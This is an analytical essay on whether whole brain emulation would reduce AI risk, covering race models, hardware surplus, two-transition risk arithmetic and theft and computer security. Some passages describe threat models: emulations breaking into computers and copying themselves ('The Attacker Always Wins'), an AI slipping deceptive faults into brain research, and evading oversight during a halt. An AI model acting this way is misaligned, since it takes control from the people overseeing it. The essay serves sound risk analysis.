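Supporters of the lead argument can reply that the lead need not be long. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 83 years in one month. Before emulation, safety researchers have to keep ahead of an AI industry that has far more people and money, and a month's head start gains them only a month. They might have a better chance in a race to emulate a brain, since winning by a small margin could be enough. They would still have to win that race, and caring about safety does not make a group better at slicing and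 modelling brains.

The reply also depends on safe AI being neither too easy nor too hard a problem. If it takes twenty years of ordinary research, people may be able to solve it before emulation arrives, but if it takes 50,000 subjective years, even Salamon's four-year lead is far too short.

### A simple model of the race

The effect of speed is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a careful group needs S subjective years to build a safe AI, and a reckless group needs R subjective years to build an unsafe one. Both run their emulations at s times human speed, with teams of the same size. The careful group gets emulations first and has a lead of L calendar years. Counting from the day it starts, the two groups finish after

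careful group: S / s

reckless group: L + R / s

The careful group finishes first if

(S − R) / s < L

As an illustration, with invented figures, let S be 500 years, R 50 years and L two years.

| Speed | Careful group finishes after | Reckless group finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 100 years | 12 years |
| 100 times | 5 years | 2 years 6 months |
| 1,000 times | 6 months | 2 years 18 days |

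The careful group loses if emulations run at 100 times human speed and wins if they run at 1,000 times, with the turning point at 225 times. At 100 times, the danger begins after two years and ends in an accident six months later. At the highest speed in the table, the careful group has a safe AI eighteen months before its rival gets any emulations, so the danger from full emulations never begins if that AI can restrain others.

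A lead of one month would be enough in this example only if the emulations ran more than 5,400 times faster than people.

Unequal speeds can matter as much as the lead. If the careful group runs at 100 times human speed but its rival can afford only 10 times, the careful group finishes after five years. The rival also needs five years of work, but it starts after a two-year delay and so finishes two years later. If a reckless group owns the larger computers, it has the speed advantage instead.

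The model leaves out several ways the careful group could fail. Its rival might read its published research, which would reduce R, or steal its emulations, which would reduce L. A third group might build an AI without using emulations. The careful group could also finish first but wrongly believe its AI is safe.

### Experiments that emulations cannot hurry

Slow training holds up both groups, but the careful one may also need trials in the ordinary world, such as observing for a year how an AI behaves with the public. Let E be the extra calendar time that the safe route needs for such experiments, compared with the reckless one. The careful group now finishes first only if

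(S − R) / s + E < L

If E is three years and the lead is two years, the emulations cannot finish before the reckless group at any speed. Even if they did all their thinking in an afternoon, they would still have to wait three years for results.

Nobody knows how large E would be. A rich group could shorten the delay by running many experiments in parallel, but not if each depended on the result of the one before. Long trials of whether an AI's behaviour changes over time would be especially hard to shorten, and the reckless group would be more likely to skip them.

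Sandberg (2018), a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, also warns that fast decisions may rest on little data, and that speeding things up can reduce safety where there is competitive pressure. A group running at 1,000 times human speed could spend a subjective decade debating what a rival was doing, with less than four days of new evidence from outside.

Slow computers also have an advantage for the emulations, because better computers help careless people do dangerous things. Salamon mentions Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. But at 1,000 times human speed, eighteen calendar months are 1,500 subjective years, so the emulations would have a very long time to study each generation of machines before a better one arrived. Salamon says the law would stop for emulations if they sped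 up whenever computers did.

The time needed for laboratory work could also lengthen the lead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that superintelligent AI would need at least about a year to develop emulation. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. Testing the method on mice might take two to four months, and scanning a human brain another two to four. A rival starting from nothing would therefore need about a year to catch up, however clever its staff were. A rival already halfway through its human scan might need only weeks, and a thief could skip the laboratory work.

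### How large the hardware surplus might be

Salamon's figure of 4,000 years requires a large hardware surplus. If the first emulation takes all the computing power its owners can buy and still runs no faster than a person, a four-year lead gives them four years of one person's thinking.

AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory. Where memory is scarce, it may be cheaper to run one emulation at ten times human speed than ten at normal speed, if the chips can exchange data quickly enough. Speed and copies aren't interchangeable for safety work, because ten researchers can check ten proofs at once but can't finish one proof ten times sooner if every step depends on the last.

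The surplus depends on which technology arrives last. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) explored this by simulating 100,000 futures. Each simulation used a random level of detail needed for an emulation, budget between a million and a billion dollars, path for computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience. The first emulation appeared when the last required technology was ready. Of the futures that produced an emulation, half did so before 2064.

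Sandberg then calculated how many emulations one could run for a million dollars at that moment. He chose that amount because an emulation would begin to compete economically with a human worker at about that price. The table compares his results with the shares from an older set of computer prices.

| Last technology to arrive | Share of futures | Share with older price data | Emulations per million dollars at the start |
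|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Between 0.001 and 1 |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Often under 1,000, but sometimes billions |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Often under 1,000, but sometimes billions |

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, there is no surplus of it, and a project with a billion dollars might manage a single emulation at normal speed. People would also have plenty of warning, since emulations of small animals would already work and human ones would clearly need only bigger computers. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps decades after the public had stopped paying attention. If scanning comes last, the first few brains scanned might serve as templates for a very large number of copies.

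The extreme results come from futures in which the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple, but nobody finds this out until computers have improved for decades. In a tenth of the futures where scanning or neuroscience comes last, a million dollars would run at least 10¹⁶ emulations. Sandberg says it's unclear how plausible these cases are. Electricity might also limit the number of copies. In most of his futures, an emulation needs far more energy than a living brain, and in some, a single emulation needs more than the world's current electricity production.

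The model's output depends heavily on its inputs, which Sandberg describes as his own guesses. With the older price data, neuroscience replaces computing as the most common bottleneck. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a blog post about an earlier version, objects that computer prices in the model reach a permanent minimum too soon, by about 2040. Sandberg later changed the price data and also tried letting prices fall without limit. He says the conclusions don't change drastically. The model is more useful for showing how much the order of discoveries matters than for predicting that order.

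### Whether emulation would be safer sooner

A large surplus helps a careful group that is far ahead, but it would help a reckless group just as much. In the invented example, a reckless group with emulations takes ten years to build its AI at five times human speed, but eighteen days at 1,000 times. Its neighbours might well find out what it was doing and stop it within ten years, but they might not even learn that it had emulations within eighteen days.

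This is a good reason to want emulation to arrive while computers are still slow. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The first emulations would be few, expensive and perhaps slower than people. Employers, courts and governments could get used to them before there were millions, and mistakes would be smaller in scale.

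Their argument partly conflicts with Salamon's. She needs fast emulations so that a lead amounts to thousands of years, while they prefer slow ones so that nobody gains too much too quickly. Speed would be an advantage if the most careful group were sure to come first by several years. But nobody can arrange that in advance, and a slow start does less damage if the wrong group wins. However, a slow start may also prolong the period of danger. In the example, a careful group at five times human speed needs a century to make its AI safe, so the world would have to rely on control or a halt to research in the meantime.

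If researchers spend more on neuroscience to reach full emulation sooner, the period of danger from partial emulations may also start sooner. This could do more harm than good if it takes decades to get from a dangerous model of the cortex to an emulation of a whole person, but it would be more worthwhile if the gap were short. Safety researchers would also have less time to prepare before either arrived.

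*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) mentions another reason to expect a gradual change, from Bostrom's 2014 book. Emulation is a brute-force method that requires enormous investment in machines for recording and scanning brains, so progress towards the first emulation is slow and fairly easy to see. Change after that point can still be fast, because a group that has spent twenty years building scanners can copy the finished file in a week.

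### The order of the research

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Suppose researchers have stored scans of a thousand people by the time someone works out how to turn a scan into a running model. Those people, with their different skills and loyalties, could then all be emulated within a short time, and they might notice one another's mistakes. If the neuroscience came first, the whole emulated workforce might be copied from the first successful scan, and every copy would have the same person's flaws.

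In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* ("ems" is his word for emulations), Hanson argues that civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or a seizure of power while emulations were taking over the economy. He thinks this transition would be least disruptive if computing power were the last technology to mature, and most disruptive if cell modelling (the science of how each type of neuron behaves) were last. He would therefore speed up cell modelling and, to a lesser extent, scanning, and he weakly favours delaying computers.

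One order of development would fit both this argument and the advice to scan before understanding. Researchers would first scan many people, then learn to model their neurons, and then wait for computers that could run the models. The first emulations would come from a varied group of people and would still be few and slow. If scanning were finished and computers were already fast, the missing cell models could arrive suddenly and set off the transition that Hanson fears.

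This order would be hard to arrange. Salamon observes that computer hardware is difficult to speed up or slow down from outside, that engineers can automate brain imaging, and that neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck. Extra money could help with scanning and neuroscience, but funders would have little influence over hardware, which this order puts last. Speeding up work on cell models would also give developers of brain-like AI what they most want. Hanson worries little that a single AI could suddenly take over the world, so this drawback matters less to him than it would to Benson-Tilsen.

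### What has happened to computing since 2013

Eckersley and Sandberg submitted their paper in July 2013. In the thirteen years since, computers have improved while human emulation has remained far off. Slow computers would have made an early start to emulation gradual, but that limit has now partly disappeared.

The price of computing has fallen more slowly than many people expected. Nvidia's GTX Titan graphics card cost $999 in 2013 and could perform about 4.5 trillion operations a second. Its RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion at the same precision, which is nearly twelve times as many per dollar. The slower of the two price trends in the 2008 roadmap would have given a factor of about eighty over those twelve years, and the faster one nearly 1,900. As late as 2015, Grace, who studied hardware prices for the research group AI Impacts, knew of no evidence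 for the slowdown that the roboticist Hans Moravec had reported in 2009.

Graphics cards are only a rough guide. AI chips have improved faster at less precise arithmetic, which might be good enough for simple models of neurons. Rich companies also own far more chips than they did in 2013, so a group could run many emulations even if each one were expensive.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would need as much computing as 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. A company with a million such chips could run between 25 and 100 emulations. With a four-year lead, each would get at most about twenty subjective years, compared with 4,000 at a thousand times human speed. The memo's figures are rough and were worked out with the help of an AI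 model. A much simpler brain model would greatly reduce the computing and cost.

If the estimate is about right, there would be no large surplus today, but there might be one by the time emulation arrives. The memo quotes Schons's optimistic guess that the first human emulation could come in the late 2040s. Running an emulation at five times human speed would now cost $4,000 to $16,000 per subjective hour. If computing per dollar keeps growing twelvefold every twelve years, that will fall to between about $28 and $110 by 2050, roughly what a skilled professional costs. On the slower of the roadmap's trends, it would fall to between 65 cents and $2.60, and a group with a working emulation could afford an enormous staff.

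Cheap chips are more certain to make extra copies affordable than extra speed. A group in 2050 might therefore have ten thousand emulated researchers who think only a few times faster than people. Such a workforce would help most with work that many people can share. If building AI recklessly mainly takes many experiments, while making it safe takes a long chain of ideas that each depend on the last, a large but slow workforce would help a reckless group more than a careful one.

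## Whether emulation before other advanced AI lowers the total risk

Emulated researchers might make the world safer even if they would help a reckless group more than a careful one, because companies can also build a misaligned AI without emulating a brain. The effect on total risk depends on whether emulation or other advanced AI comes first, and on how the first changes the danger from the second.

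### Why emulation might be the safer way in

In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports this result and suggests that emulations might help because psychologists already know a lot about people. A project could therefore decide years in advance whom to scan and what rules would give the emulations good reasons to behave well. A project can't prepare this way for an AI whose design doesn't exist yet.

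Salamon also thinks emulations would change how people design AI. A team with powerful computers and little time to think will tend to try a huge number of designs and keep whatever works. If the same computers gave the team decades of subjective time, it would have time to find out why a design works before building it.

80,000 Hours adds that emulation would give more warning than other kinds of AI, because researchers will very probably emulate a roundworm before they emulate a person.

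In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubts several of these advantages. He agrees that people would probably understand an emulation's abilities better than those of a new kind of AI. But managers who know what an emulated chip designer can do today may still not know how she will respond once they alter her brain to make her cleverer. Careful engineers might be able to design an AI that stays predictable as it improves. Today's language models are nothing like that, so this comparison makes the AI that companies are building look more predictable than it is.

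Bostrom also thinks an emulation might need to be very accurate to inherit the original person's motives. Even then, superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world might change an exceptionally good person. He grants that an emulation would be more likely to have human-like motives than an AI that cared only about making paperclips.

Some people hope that emulations would progress more slowly from human to superhuman ability. They use computing power less efficiently than a purpose-built AI could, and they might surpass people only in speed and numbers. Slower progress would give people more time to react, but it would also let more groups catch up, and Bostrom doubts that a world of competing powers would be better. *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, notes for an online reading group on his book, finds it unclear whether the change would be slower, because progress in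 emulation could be abrupt. Sandberg's simulations showed how this could happen if neuroscience were the last technology to mature.

### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's main objection is that emulation wouldn't remove the danger from other AI. He expects mature AI to become more powerful than any copied brain. Building AI first would mean one dangerous transition, while emulating brains first would mean two, the arrival of emulation and later the arrival of AI. Emulation developed after AI would be useful mainly for preserving individual minds.

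Let a be the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in disaster, and b the chance that AI later does so, given that the world has survived emulation. Let c be the chance of disaster if people build AI without having emulation. The world gets as far as the second transition with probability 1 − a, so the total risk with emulation first is

a + (1 − a)b

This is less than c only if

b < (c − a) / (1 − a)

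Nobody knows these probabilities, so the numbers are only illustrations. If a is 20% and c is 50%, b must be below 37.5%. Emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by a quarter just to make up for the risk of their own arrival. The table gives the upper limit on b for other values of a and c.

| Risk from emulation's arrival (a) | If c is 20% | If c is 50% | If c is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 47% | 79% |
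| 20% | Never safer | 37.5% | 75% |
| 40% | Never safer | 17% | 67% |

The more dangerous AI would be without emulation, the less emulations have to reduce that danger for the total risk to fall. Somebody who thinks AI built by ordinary humans has an 80% chance of ending in disaster therefore has less to lose by trying emulation first than somebody who puts the chance at 20%. Bostrom doesn't use numbers, but he similarly thinks emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI.

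Many of the accidents that a reckless group could cause count towards b. If a company's emulated researchers build a misaligned AI, the disaster comes in the second transition, although emulation made it possible. If the company edits away an emulation's values and the emulation does the damage herself, that counts towards a. So b depends heavily on who has the emulations. Suppose b is 10% if a careful group dominates the technology and 80% if a reckless one does. If a is 20% and c is 50%, developing emulation first lowers the total risk only if the reckless group's chance of dominating is below about 39%.

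Bostrom thinks b would probably be lower than c. Emulations would be closer to the AI in speed and number than ordinary people are, and so better able to control it, though the gap could still be wide. If they were somewhat more intelligent than most people, they would be less likely to make mistakes in designing it. A careful group could also use its lead for safety research. But he finds it very unclear whether this would make up for the added risk of the first transition.

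### How much emulations could help

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AI built from scratch, brain-like AI and emulation, and argues that developing emulation first would be safest. He accepts that a second transition, from emulation to other advanced AI, would probably follow. But he thinks the first transition would be much less dangerous than the second, and that emulations would make the second considerably safer.

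Eth gives several reasons for expecting the first transition to go well. Brains can tolerate small errors, so a slightly inaccurate copy might still be sane. Psychologists and psychiatrists know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, whereas nobody has comparable experience with an AI built from scratch. Eth also points out that the world already contained seven billion minds of human intelligence and none of them had taken it over. He expects the brain's messy structure to limit how quickly an emulation could improve itself, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one.

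An emulation of ordinary intelligence might become dangerous by making ten thousand copies of herself in a week or living through a century in a year, even if nobody ever improved her brain. None of the seven billion people she is compared with could do either, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

Eth's case for a safer second transition depends on whom people scan. He expects them to prefer candidates more ethical than themselves, especially while the technology is new and the public is arguing about who should be copied. He admits that unethical people might have the means to get themselves scanned, and that market forces could matter more than this preference, as in Hanson's *The Age of Em*, where employers in an economy run by emulations copy whoever earns the most.

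According to Eth, this market would help with AI safety in some ways. Hanson expects most emulations to be more intelligent, rational and patient than most people today, and to make fewer mistakes. On weaker evidence, he also expects them to be better at coordinating, more law-abiding and more concerned with preparing for big disasters. But their economy would be far more competitive than ours, so firms might decide they couldn't afford AI safety work, and not give even patient, accurate researchers the time to do it.

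Emulations might also improve AI training. Developers can train an AI by having people judge its behaviour, but people can give only so many judgements in a month. Eth suggests that fast emulations could give many more, and he cites Hanson's estimate that they might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people. If they ran only a few times faster, most of the extra judgements would have to come from copies. A million judgements from copies of one chip designer might teach an AI her values very precisely but would teach it little about anybody else's, so the developers would need emulations of many different people.

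Eth argues that if a highly competent team of emulations couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to manage it. This is persuasive about ability, but the team's employer could still release the AI before the team had finished.

### Aiming for emulation and getting brain-like AI

Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-like AI is probably the most dangerous of the three. He sketches a curve of how safe an AI would be against how closely it resembles a human brain. As engineers borrow more from the brain, the design becomes messier and it gets harder to give the AI the values they want. The AI has human values of its own, such as compassion, only when it copies the brain very closely. Safety therefore falls at first and then rises steeply, like the letter J. A project that tries to copy a brain but gets only part of the way could produce an AI at the bottom of the curve.

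Emulation could be a bad goal even if it would be the best outcome. Bostrom considers a case where emulation is best, AI built from scratch is second best and brain-like AI is worst. In that case, people who pursue emulation might end up with brain-like AI, when they could have had AI built from scratch if they hadn't tried to copy the brain.

Let q be the chance that an effort to achieve emulation produces brain-like AI first, and n the chance that brain-like AI then ends in disaster. The total risk from making the effort is

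qn + (1 − q)(a + (1 − a)b)

Suppose emulations are so helpful that b is only 20%. With a still at 20%, the risk from emulation first is 36%, below the 50% for AI built directly. But if q is 50% and n is 70%, the total risk from making the effort is 53%, so it would be better not to try. The effort is worthwhile in this example only if q is below about 41%.

Bostrom sees this as a reason against promoting emulation. The strength of this reason depends on how often partial emulations would give AI developers something useful, and Benson-Tilsen and his critics disagree about that. Eth would speed up emulation only in ways that raise the chance that it comes first without raising the chance that brain-like AI does.

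His candidate is nanoscale neural probes, which would record chemical and electrical activity throughout a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because a scan of dead tissue can't show the processing inside living cells and synapses. A developer of brain-like AI might manage with general principles and invent substitutes for whatever was still unknown. Probes would therefore help emulation more than brain-like AI, which would narrow the gap between the two.

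But probes would also help brain-like AI catch up with AI built from scratch. Eth thinks they could reduce the danger anyway, because a small speedup matters more when two technologies would arrive close together. Suppose brain-like AI would arrive two years before emulation but twenty years after AI built from scratch. Bringing emulation forward by three years relative to brain-like AI would make emulation arrive first of the two, while bringing brain-like AI forward by three years relative to AI built from scratch would still leave it seventeen years behind.

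The argument depends on this description of the gaps being correct. It also assumes that brain-like AI and emulation need quite different data, but records of how living synapses change are exactly what a developer would want in order to copy how the brain learns. Probes good enough for emulation could therefore also supply what brain-like AI is missing.

### The 2011 workshop

In 2011, the Singularity Institute asked participants in a two-day workshop after that year's Singularity Summit which technology should come first. The participants gave a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first, whether or not it was friendly. Even so, their collective best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology.

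If every outcome that isn't good counts as a disaster, a 14% chance of a good outcome means c is about 86%. With a at 20%, emulation first would be safer as long as b was below 82.5%, so people this pessimistic might be expected to welcome almost any alternative.

The participants treated timing as the most important tiebreaker. They thought that advancing emulation research would, if anything, make superintelligent machines arrive sooner, leaving people less well prepared. This is compatible with the 2009 poll, which covered only whether emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. Someone can hope that emulation comes first and still oppose funding it, because the funding might make dangerous AI arrive sooner without changing which technology comes first.

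The timing argument applies equally to work on AI built from scratch. It also assumes that people would use the extra years well. If they spent those years building faster computers and did little safety research, a later arrival might be no safer, and a larger hardware surplus could make it more dangerous.

In its report on the workshop, the institute admitted that the exercise had many design shortcomings. The estimates came from people who had chosen to attend an event about the dangers and promise of AI, and nobody could check them against past cases. The 14% also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Participants might disagree, for example, about whether an AI that kept people comfortable but made every important decision for them would be a success or a disaster. The exercise is better evidence of how a group of worried people weighed the arguments than of the actual odds.

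### What is left of the question in 2026

In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, and he inferred that speeding it up would make a difference mainly if other AI arrived late. He thought promoting emulation would appeal most to someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, wasn't too worried about brain-like AI or a second transition, and wanted superintelligence neither very early nor very late. This person would also have to expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervened.

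That belief is very hard to defend in late 2026. Companies sell AI built from scratch that writes software and helps with research, while nobody has fully emulated even a worm.

Even when AI was much weaker, researchers disagreed about emulation as a route to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to it, allowing more than one answer. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose emulation, but 46% of those from a conference on artificial general intelligence did. The most cited authors worked mainly on other approaches and may have known little about brain scanning, but events so far support their view.

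The two-transition arithmetic still holds, but for fewer possible futures. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI built from scratch arrives first whatever emulation researchers do. In the other 5% of cases, suppose a push for emulation lowers the risk from 50% to 36%, with no danger of producing brain-like AI. The push then lowers the total risk by 0.7 percentage points. If the same research also gave AI companies a few useful ideas and raised the risk from their systems by one point, the push would do slightly more harm than good.

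A real reduction of 0.7 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe would still be worth a lot of money. But funders would have to be confident that the side effects didn't outweigh it, and nobody can estimate either to within a percentage point. 80,000 Hours considers emulation research potentially very valuable if other AI is dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. The second condition now looks much harder to meet than the first.

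Some people think faster progress in AI makes emulation more urgent. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) asked whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward enough for human-like software to exist before more dangerous AI arrived. According to the organisers, this would work only if advanced AI was not about to arrive, if money and effort could greatly speed up emulation, and if the hurry didn't create new risks or ethical problems. The institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, has continued to fund the field. The page for *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) describes advanced neurotechnology as a possible defence against AI and lists $5 million a year in research grants and a $1 million prize for progress on "lo-fi" emulations.

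A low-fidelity emulation is more likely to arrive before other advanced AI because it leaves out more of the brain's detail. But it may be closer to the bottom of Eth's curve, where an AI has some of the brain's abilities without its human values.

### Using AI to make emulations

If advanced AI comes before emulation, people might use it to make emulations. In her talk, Salamon mentioned the possibility that a partly controlled AI would help create emulations, which would then help design a more advanced AI. AI already traces neurons, and a stronger system might also work out how each cell behaves from its shape and chemistry.

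For this to reduce the risk, AI has to become good enough to finish the neuroscience before it becomes too dangerous to use. Developers would then have to hold back stronger systems while laboratories did the physical work, which could take a year or more even with superintelligent help. A company a few months ahead of its competitors would find it very hard to hold back alone.

The same AI could probably also do safety research directly, so its owners would need a reason to spend a year on brain emulation instead. One possible reason is that brain models are easier to check. Researchers can compare a model of a mouse with a living mouse, but they have no safe superintelligent AI to compare with a proposed design for one. They might therefore be more likely to notice mistakes or deception by the AI in brain research. The emulations could then judge the harder safety work. However, animal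 tests might not reveal a fault that affected only human values, and an AI with bad goals could have a reason to introduce one.

AI help would also make emulation available to more groups. If a project that once needed hundreds of specialists needed only a capable AI, some scanners and a preserved brain, a careless company could do it. Emulation is now relatively easy to see coming because it takes years of visible preparation, but with AI help those years might shrink to a few months.

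### Emulation during a halt to other AI

Governments could also let emulation arrive first by halting other advanced AI. A thirty-year halt would give emulation enough time, so the case for it would no longer depend on the two technologies being almost equally close. Emulations could then work on AI safety before anyone resumed building powerful systems. On this view, people should pursue emulation only during such a halt, because without one it would probably come too late to help and the research might still benefit AI companies.

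A halt makes the case for emulation stronger, but it also removes much of the hurry. If governments could maintain the halt, ordinary researchers would also have thirty years to work on safety. Emulation would be worth its risks only if the safety problem was too hard for them or the halt was likely to fail before they solved it.

Emulation could also make the halt fail. Governments might enforce it by limiting large collections of AI chips, but a human emulation might need thousands of chips, so an emulation project would need an exemption. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the exempt computers were running only the permitted emulations and that the emulations weren't designing an AI.

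Partial emulations would also become more tempting, since a model of the cortex that could learn might be the most powerful system anyone could legally build. Its owners could describe it as a step towards emulating a person. Governments could reduce this danger by allowing projects to scan brains and map their wiring while forbidding anyone to train brain models on commercial tasks. They would still have to decide when a project could run its first human emulation, and whether to trust the group that made it.

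## How secrecy, openness and theft decide who gets the technology

A government can decide whom to trust with brain emulation only if the technology stays with the groups it has chosen. Some parts weigh tonnes and would be hard to steal, but others could be taken across the world in a week without the owner noticing.

### What could spread

| What could spread | How easily others can copy it | Whether anyone can take it back |
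|---|---|---|
| Scanning machines | Slowly, since a rival must buy or build thousands of them | Yes, because someone can seize or switch off a machine |
| Brain data | Raw images very slowly, wiring maps much faster | No, once outsiders have a copy |
| Modelling software | In minutes | No |
| Finished emulations | In days, over a fast link | Only if the owner can find and delete every copy |
| Trained staff | Training takes years, but changing jobs takes weeks | No, because people can't unlearn what they know |
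| Knowledge that it can be done | As fast as news travels | No |

The images of one human brain would be hard to steal because of their size. At more than 2,000 exabytes, they would fill about 100 million twenty-terabyte hard drives. A network link that could carry a finished level 4 emulation in a week would need about 5,000 years to carry the images. A thief would do better to take the emulation, which would fit on 400 of those drives. The owner could make that difficult too by using a slower connection to the outside world. At one gigabit a second, copying the emulation would take two years.

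*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that a scan is useless without a model of how neurons work, and that the model can't reproduce a particular person without a scan. It predicts that scanning a human brain will always be a large physical undertaking. If a group published its modelling software but kept its scans secret, everyone else would therefore still have to do a lot of slicing and imaging.

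Scans need guarding long before anyone can run them, because a stolen scan can't be made useless by changing it, as a stolen password can. If a thief copied a chip designer's scan in 2040 and in 2055 somebody published a way to run it, the thief could start running her that year.

A finished emulation is the most valuable thing to steal. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues that scanning one brain and copying the software would probably take fewer resources than scanning many brains. Engineers would also have to make the emulation faster or more efficient only once. A thief who copied the finished software would get the benefit of both the scanning and the engineering without repeating either. The victim would still have the original, so it might not notice the theft and might keep planning around a four-year lead it no longer had.

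It may also be unclear who the victim of a theft is. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has warned that people could bootleg digital minds and dispute who owns a brain scan. The designer's family, her employer and the scanning company might each claim the right to make copies, and each would then have to keep its own copy safe.

Anyone who stole an emulation would still need computers to run it. If one emulation needs 10,000 or more AI chips, few criminals could run it today unless they also stole the computing power. The most likely thief is therefore a government or company that already has a large data centre.

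Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as how to stop a very thin slice of brain from tearing. Even without that knowledge, learning that something is possible can be enough to start a rival project. In the early nineteenth century Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read English, noticed that white settlers communicated by making marks on paper, and he spent about twelve years inventing a writing system for his own language. Similarly, every rival that heard about a working human emulation would know that its money wouldn't be wasted.

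### Open research and secure computers

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open research would make whole brain emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They are referring to open science and open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and which would not require anyone to publish a person's brain.

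If computers were secure, openness would make it harder for one group to build a large secret lead, because others could read its methods. Outside scientists could also find mistakes in a brain model before anyone relied on it, and governments would have some idea of what to expect.

Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried that private AI development at large companies could give a few people too much power (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, 2015). He thought openness might reduce this risk, though people would have to weigh this benefit against the drawbacks of openness.

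Emulation could concentrate power even more. Eckersley noted that a billionaire who is a bad leader will probably fail to build a successful organisation. An emulation with a thousand times the resources could run a thousand times as many copies of itself, which would share its goal and need little management.

If computers were insecure, the same publications would help thieves. Anyone who stole a scan could run it with the published software, and anyone who had an emulation but few computers could break into other people's. The groups best at breaking in would gain most, and they might not be at all careful about AI.

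Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in processing time. A group that wants more copies of its emulations then has to buy or rent more computers, which limits its growth and makes it easier to notice. If processing time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

They tentatively recommend open research because they find some arguments that computers can be secured. *Uphold Voluntarism*, an essay on digital defence, argues that software can have nearly perfect boundaries using very few resources, whereas enough force can break through any physical wall. Modern processors can keep programs out of one another's memory, and modern encryption is, for practical purposes, close to unbreakable. Engineers have also proved mathematically that the code of seL4, a small operating-system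 core, does what its specification requires.

A proof about software can't protect a computer whose hardware leaks secrets. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, Eckersley said he believed that engineers would have to rebuild computer hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. An attacker can learn secrets by measuring a chip's timing, power use or radio emissions. Computers also contain many smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody has thoroughly re-engineered to resist modern attacks. Eckersley added that corporate AI researchers have more reason to be first than to work on security.

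The case for openness depends on security that most computers didn't have when Eckersley and Sandberg wrote, and it mainly concerns theft and the balance of power. Secure computers wouldn't stop a reckless company from buying its own machines, following the published instructions and accidentally building a misaligned AI. Openness would make more companies able to do so.

### When the attacker always wins

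Eckersley and Sandberg's paper includes a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins", which a post on a science-fiction forum, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, calls intriguing and disturbing. If any competent attacker can break into any computer, a group of emulations can seize machines, fill them with copies of itself and use those copies to seize more. If the number of copies doubled every week, one emulation would become more than a thousand in ten weeks. But if each copy needed 10,000 chips, a thousand copies would need ten million. Slow computers would make the arrival of emulation less dangerous partly by limiting this spread.

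Groups that might lose everything to a break-in would also have a reason to attack first. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that emulations with reason to fear other emulations may have this incentive, and that the attacks could escalate in unexpected ways.

A simple model shows how much depends on security. Suppose two groups each value peace and victory at 1 and defeat at 0. Whoever attacks first wins with probability w, and each group thinks there is a probability t that the other will attack if it waits. The expected values are

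attacking: w

waiting: (1 − t) + t(1 − w) = 1 − tw

Attacking is better if

t > (1 − w) / w

If the first attacker wins 90% of the time, a group is better off attacking when it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to attack. If the first attacker wins 60% of the time, the threshold is 67%. At 50%, a group never gains by attacking. The model ignores deaths, talks and the chance that both sides lose, but it shows why better defences could keep the peace even between groups that distrust each other.

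Fear of attack also makes an AI accident more likely. A group that could lose its computers any week has little reason to spend a subjective year testing its next AI, and may be tempted to put a faster, less well-tested AI in charge of its defence.

### How AI has changed hacking

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became much better at finding flaws in software and combining them into a working attack. *Uphold Voluntarism* observes that a physical attack requires at least some of the attacker's attention for each victim, whereas a software attack typically requires nothing extra. But a human hacker still had to spend time studying an unusual, well-defended laboratory, and AI can now do much of this work.

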